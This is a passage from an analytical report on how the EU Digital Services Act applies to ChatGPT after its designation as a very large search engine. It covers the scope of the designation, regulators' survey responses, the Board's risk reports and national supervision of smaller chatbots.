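Earlier designations give this narrow reading some support. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its messaging, and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature. Public posts in those apps are fairly easy to separate from private messages, but a single ChatGPT conversation can switch between answers that use web search and answers that don't.

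Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the DSA could cover the chat function without classifying it as search. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function may be one of them. In its release, the Commission also mentions its power to investigate any related system "where applicable". Covering the chat function could matter most for a teenager who talks to ChatGPT about self-harm without triggering a search. Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require emergency mechanisms for such cases, but he too leaves open whether the designation covers the whole service.

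Press accounts also differ on when the added duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, PPC Land gives the end of December, and the Commission's release says "by January 2027". If OpenAI received the decision on 31 August, its four months end on 31 December, which would make the November date a month too early.

### What the search-engine label leaves out

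| Duty | Whom it binds | Does it apply to ChatGPT as a very large search engine? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, risk reduction, yearly audit | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
| Data access for researchers, public archive of advertisements | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
| A recommender option without profiling | Very large platforms and search engines that use recommender systems | Only if ChatGPT uses a recommender system |
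| A way to report illegal content, reasons for restrictions | Hosting services | Only for any part that is also a hosting service |
| Complaint handling, trusted flaggers, labels on advertisements, bans on manipulative design, protection of minors | Online platforms | Only for any part that is also a platform |

The search-engine label affects which advertising rules apply to ChatGPT. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users in Europe in August 2026. It will have to keep a public archive of them, but classification as a search engine does not oblige OpenAI to mark each one under Article 26. PPC Land lists Article 26 and Article 28's ban on profiling minors among the rules that now apply, but both bind only online platforms. OpenAI must still assess the risks that its advertising system and its chatbot pose to minors.

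If custom GPTs make part of ChatGPT a platform, the ordinary platform duties apply to that part without any designation. The Commission's release does not mention custom GPTs.

Stan argues that the platform label would have given OpenAI a "liability shield", because platform law protects companies that host other people's content. This probably overstates the effect, since the DSA's exemption for hosts covers only information that users provide. OpenAI would still have had to persuade a court that the model's answers count as user-provided information, though calling ChatGPT a platform might have made that argument easier.

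The scope of the duties that do apply is also uncertain. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law in Amsterdam, asked in Jahangir's article whether researchers' access could extend to training data or the model's weights. Bassini asked when a chatbot that adapts its answers to earlier conversations counts as using a recommender system. If it does, OpenAI may have to offer a version that does not profile the user.

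### Court action and other chatbots

Companies normally have two months and ten days from notification to ask the General Court to annul a decision, so OpenAI's deadline would have been around 10 November 2026. No outlet appears to have reported a challenge by early December, but the Court usually publishes new cases some weeks after it receives them.

The Commission named no other chatbot in its release. Mast expects the Commission to designate others with comparable search functions once they pass 45 million users. *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, advises providers of assistants with live web search to start preparing their risk assessments. The same reasoning would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that answers only from its training data, however many users it has.

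## What did the Board and the national regulators contribute?

National regulators contributed to the 2025 review mainly by reporting how the DSA fits with other EU laws. The Commission cited no opinion from the Board on whether the DSA covers standalone chatbots, and reported no survey question on the issue. The Board has since warned about the risks of chatbots, mostly in connection with services the Commission had already designated.

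### Three channels into the review

The evidence section of the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2025) shows that national authorities had three ways to contribute to the report. The Board's working groups discussed the DSA's interaction with other laws at several meetings. Member states supplied information through the Digital Services Expert Group, a separate forum where their public bodies meet the Commission. The Commission also ran a survey of coordinators and other authorities, alongside surveys of companies and civil society groups.

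Only the survey left a detailed public record. The Commission credited the Board with coordinating analysis of "emerging issues" but did not report what the working groups concluded. It linked their discussions to other laws rather than to the DSA's service categories. Because the Commission also relied on a contractor's study and its own experience, it is unclear how much the regulators influenced its conclusion on AI.

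The Board worked on other subjects in the months before the review. At its meeting on 27 June 2025, it focused on financial scams, the safety of minors and researchers' access to data, according to a press statement by the European Board for Digital Services (2025).

### What the national authorities reported

The survey drew responses from 56 authorities in 25 member states, all except Hungary and Poland. Each state has only one coordinator, so at least 31 of the responses came from other bodies, including data protection, consumer, media and postal regulators. Only 38 authorities counted the DSA among the laws most relevant to their work.

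Sixteen authorities named artificial intelligence as relevant. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because an authority preparing to enforce the AI Act would also have named artificial intelligence.

The responses were also unevenly spread. Austria sent eight and Germany five, but Ireland sent only two, although 15 of the 25 services designated by then were established there. At least one of the Irish responses came from the competition and consumer authority, not the coordinator.

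Half of the authorities (28) reported provisions that overlap with the DSA, and six reported conflicts or contradictions. Among those that gave details, nine pointed to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and seven to the GDPR. Only one raised the AI Act. It was unsure whether coordinators, data protection authorities or the new AI regulators should police manipulative designs that use AI, but it gave no specific case. The 2026 omnibus has since partly settled this by giving the AI Office sole power to enforce the AI Act over AI in designated services.

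Open disputes over who is in charge appear to be uncommon: 43 of the 56 authorities said they never or rarely had one. Their comments describe more ordinary difficulties:

- Ireland's consumer authority said that traders can face a consumer-law investigation and a DSA inquiry at the same time. It blamed this partly on having no access to the Irish coordinator's working groups and internal wiki.
- The Dutch regulator ACM, which enforces both the DSA and consumer law, was the subject of another comment. About 80% of the complaints received did not concern a breach of the DSA but possibly one of consumer law, and had to go to a different team.
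- Italy's communications authority said that other regulators had begun using consumer law against interface designs and misleading terms that the DSA also covers.

The authorities came closest to addressing the chatbot dispute when the European Commission asked them why people complain to the wrong regulator. Seven authorities blamed unclear definitions, and the comments mentioned uncertainty about what counts as an "intermediary service". Whether the DSA covers a chatbot depends on that term, but the Commission's staff recorded the answer as a reason for misdirected complaints and did not connect it with AI.

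Forty authorities suggested improvements. Twenty-two asked for clearer guidance with practical examples, 17 for closer coordination between regulators, 11 for a clearer division of responsibilities, and 10 for consistent definitions across EU laws.

The survey questions that the staff reported were about overlaps, responsibilities, complaints and how well users know their rights. None was about whether a generative AI service can be a platform or a search engine. The answers therefore do not show whether regulators think the DSA covers chatbots, and they neither support nor undermine the staff's view that the existing categories are "future proof".

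### How the companies' answers differed

The parallel survey of companies had 21 respondents, including 11 providers of designated services and several trade associations. The respondents complained more about the rules themselves than the authorities did.

| | National authorities (56) | Companies and associations (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Found overlapping provisions | 50% | 71% |
| Found conflicting or contradictory provisions | 11% | 62% |
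| Want fewer overlaps between rules | 23% | 76% |
| Want clearer indications of which law applies | 43% | 57% |
| Want more coordination between authorities | 46% | 38% |
| Want clearer information about users' rights | 54% | 10% |

The difference probably arises because a regulator usually enforces a few laws and can refer other matters elsewhere, while a company has to comply with every law that applies to it. Companies also have an interest in lighter regulation, and 21 responses are too few to represent the industry.

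Both the staff and one technology association noted that "systemic risk" means different things in the AI Act and the DSA. Very large services expected the DSA to seem less relevant as AI and data regulation gained importance. The DSA has since become more relevant to at least one company, OpenAI.

### Generative AI in the Board's risk reports

The Board published its first yearly report on systemic risks on 18 November 2025, one day after the Commission published the review. The Croatian regulator HAKOM listed the effect of generative AI on online platforms among its key findings, along with risks to mental health and minors.

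According to the children's rights network Eurochild, the Board compiled that report from the risk assessments and audits that designated services had published. No chatbot had yet been designated in its own right, so the report's main sources could cover generative AI only as it affected platforms and search engines.

The second report, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), has the same limitation. The Board adopted it on 1 July 2026, two months before ChatGPT's designation. The report drew on assessments by the services already designated and on evidence from researchers and civil society groups.

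This time the Board put particular emphasis on minors, and it named AI systems as one of the factors that can increase the risks to them. It described three problems:

- People may use generative features inside very large services in ways that harm minors.
- Sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, have spread widely on some services.
- Chatbots have raised concerns about minors' mental well-being and about the spread of illegal content such as child sexual abuse material.

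The Board also quoted from the companies' own assessments. Google, for instance, considered the risk that generative AI could write instructions for abusing children or help offenders groom them. This harm comes from text that a system writes for one person, not from a post that many people see. Providers can evidently assess this kind of risk under the DSA's existing headings, which is useful evidence for OpenAI's first assessment.

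The report is less helpful on what a chatbot provider should do about the risks. Its section on search engines describes measures such as ranking harmful results lower, prioritising official information about elections, and directing people who search for self-harm or suicide towards family, friends and professionals. A chatbot could fairly easily direct people to the same kinds of support. Ranking is harder to apply to a chatbot, because it usually writes one answer rather than a list of results.

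OpenAI cannot treat these measures as an approved standard either. Under Article 35(2), the Board is supposed to report best practices, but both editions of its report describe what companies do without calling any of it "best" or even "good" practice. The Board also said that nothing in the second report is guidance on how to comply.

### The chatbot statement and later meetings

The Board addressed chatbots most directly in a statement in early February 2026. It called for coordinated action on the new risks they create, as summarised in MLex's *Co-ordinated action needed on AI chatbot risks, EU digital regulators say* (2026). The Board described AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent as illegal and unacceptable, and reminded platforms of their duties under the DSA.

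The Board also welcomed the Commission's investigation into Grok, which is based on X's duties as a designated platform. MLex's summary does not mention a position on whether a standalone chatbot has duties of its own.

The Board met on 15 April 2026, five days after a Commission spokesman said that the analysis of ChatGPT was still under way. In its press statement, the Board reported discussions of age verification, the protection of minors and its own working methods, but did not mention how to classify chatbots (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). It had also told the Commission that the preliminary findings against TikTok and four pornographic platforms were well supported by evidence.

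At the July meeting, members discussed the second risk report and researchers' access to data. Coordinators had received 77 applications for access by then, according to *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second annual report* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Such access could eventually give the Board better evidence on AI than the companies' own accounts.

The Board then held its first joint meeting with its counterpart for media regulators. According to the Media Board (2026), the two boards discussed how the DSA fits with two media laws, the European Media Freedom Act and the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. The Media Board did not list the AI Act among the laws discussed.

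National authorities could still influence ChatGPT's designation without going through the Board. The designation procedure draws on their input, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight*. Under Article 33, that input comes mainly from the provider's home state, which for OpenAI is Ireland. The coordinators in the other 26 member states had no comparable formal role.

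### Who supervises a smaller chatbot?

If the DSA covers a chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, national regulators supervise it. The coordinator in the provider's home state has to decide how to classify the service without a designation decision to rely on.

Suppose a French company offers a chatbot with web search to 10 million people across the EU. France's coordinator, the media regulator Arcom, would supervise it. A mother in Germany who believes the chatbot encouraged her daughter's eating disorder could complain to the German coordinator, which would pass the complaint to Arcom. The German coordinator could also ask Arcom to investigate, and Arcom would normally have two months to reply. If at least three coordinators suspected a breach that affected people in their countries, the Board could make the request on their behalf under Article 58.

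What Arcom could do next would depend on the classification:

| If the chatbot is... | What Arcom could enforce under the DSA |
|---|---|
| A search engine | Basic duties, such as clear terms and a contact point, and the duty to publish user numbers |
| An online platform, for example because users publish their own chatbots on it | The basic duties, the duties of hosts and, unless the company is small, the platform duties, including protection of minors |
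| Not an intermediary service | Nothing |

A "small" company has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. An intermediary service that is directed mainly at minors, or that mostly minors use, must explain its terms in a way they can understand. This basic duty could matter for chatbots aimed at children.

Arcom could not require the company in any of these cases to assess systemic risks as OpenAI must, even though the daughter in the example would be just as vulnerable.

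Coordinators also help identify services that are becoming too large for national supervision. They must tell the Commission if they have reason to think that a platform or search engine has reached the threshold. For a chatbot, this works only if the coordinator and the provider agree that it is a platform or search engine.

Other laws would cover part of the gap, notably the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation. If the French company had built its chatbot on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would normally enforce the ban. If it used another company's model, national market surveillance authorities would usually do so. The DSA is enforced where the provider is based, but product laws are generally enforced where the user lives, so authorities in several countries could examine the same chatbot.

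Member states have limited room to close the gap with national laws. The DSA fully harmonises the rules for intermediary services, so if smaller chatbots count as such services, the Commission would probably object to a French law requiring them to assess systemic risks. Otherwise, the DSA would not block such a law, although the AI Act or the EU's rules on cross-border online services might. Bringing smaller chatbots under the DSA could therefore add few duties for their providers while making it harder for national governments to impose stricter ones.
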